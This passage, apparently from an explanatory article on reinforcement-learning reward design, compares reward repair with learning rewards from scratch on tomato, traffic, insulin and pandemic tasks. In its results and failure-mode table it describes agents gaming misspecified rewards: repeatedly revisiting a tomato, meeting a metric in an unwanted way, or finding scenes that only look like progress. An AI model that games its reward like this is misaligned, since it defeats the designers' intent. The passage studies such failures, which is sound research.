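After two rounds, repairing the reward function worked much better than learning one from scratch on three tasks and equally well on traffic. Those rounds took 722 comparisons for traffic and for the tomatoes, 3,042 for insulin and 12,482 for the pandemic. Averaged over three training runs, repair matched or beat every other method on all four tasks by the end of training. Learning from scratch was also less stable. After 1,800 comparisons on the tomato grid, the reward function learned from scratch rewarded every visit to a tomato instead of only the first, so the agent kept returning to the same one.

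The software simulated all of these comparisons from the true reward, with some random errors, rather than collecting them from people. At the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues reported for short clips, a person would need 10 to 17 hours to make 12,482 comparisons, and judging a whole pandemic would take longer than judging a two-second clip. A person might not need to make that many, because each round's 6,241 pairs come from only 158 runs, which could be ranked with far fewer comparisons.

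The need for a reference policy is less limiting than it sounds. A policy with random settings worked about as well as the ones in the table, probably because the reference mainly serves to give the software different behavior to compare. In theory, with unlimited, error-free comparisons based on regret, the best policy under the repaired reward is at least as good as the reference policy. That guarantee is weak if the reference acts at random.

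The repaired rewards also passed a version of the test McKinney and colleagues used, in which new agents train on an old reward. The new agents did nearly as well as possible on the pandemic, traffic and insulin tasks, but results on the insulin task eventually got worse when training continued well beyond the original number of steps.

### What people still have to supply

| Method | A person supplies | A likely failure |
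|---|---|---|
| Reward code selected by a metric | A task description, simulator code and the metric | The agent meets the metric in an unwanted way |
| Reward code selected from video | A detailed instruction | The judging model misses a fault |
| Progress scores | Demonstrations with marked stages | The robot finds a scene that only looks like progress |
| Inverse reward design | A written reward and a model of the conditions it was meant for | The robot avoids harmless things, or the reward was wrong even in those conditions |
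| Learned weights for hints | Hints and a correct original reward | The agent earns too little original reward to compare weights |
| Reward repair | A written reward, a reference policy and comparisons | No recorded run shows the fault |

Reward code is the easiest of these to check, because an engineer can read it and change a line. Progress scores and learned corrections are as hard to inspect as any other reward model. But reward repair starts from a readable reward function, and the size of the correction shows which behaviour the designer misjudged.

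The best method also depends on what the designer knows. A designer who can measure success in a simulator but can't get an agent to learn would gain most from a code search. For the CARLA driving reward, Knox and colleagues struggled even to define progress, so a code search would have no sound metric for choosing among candidates. Comparisons could still correct the crash penalty, but only if they included a run in which the car crashed.
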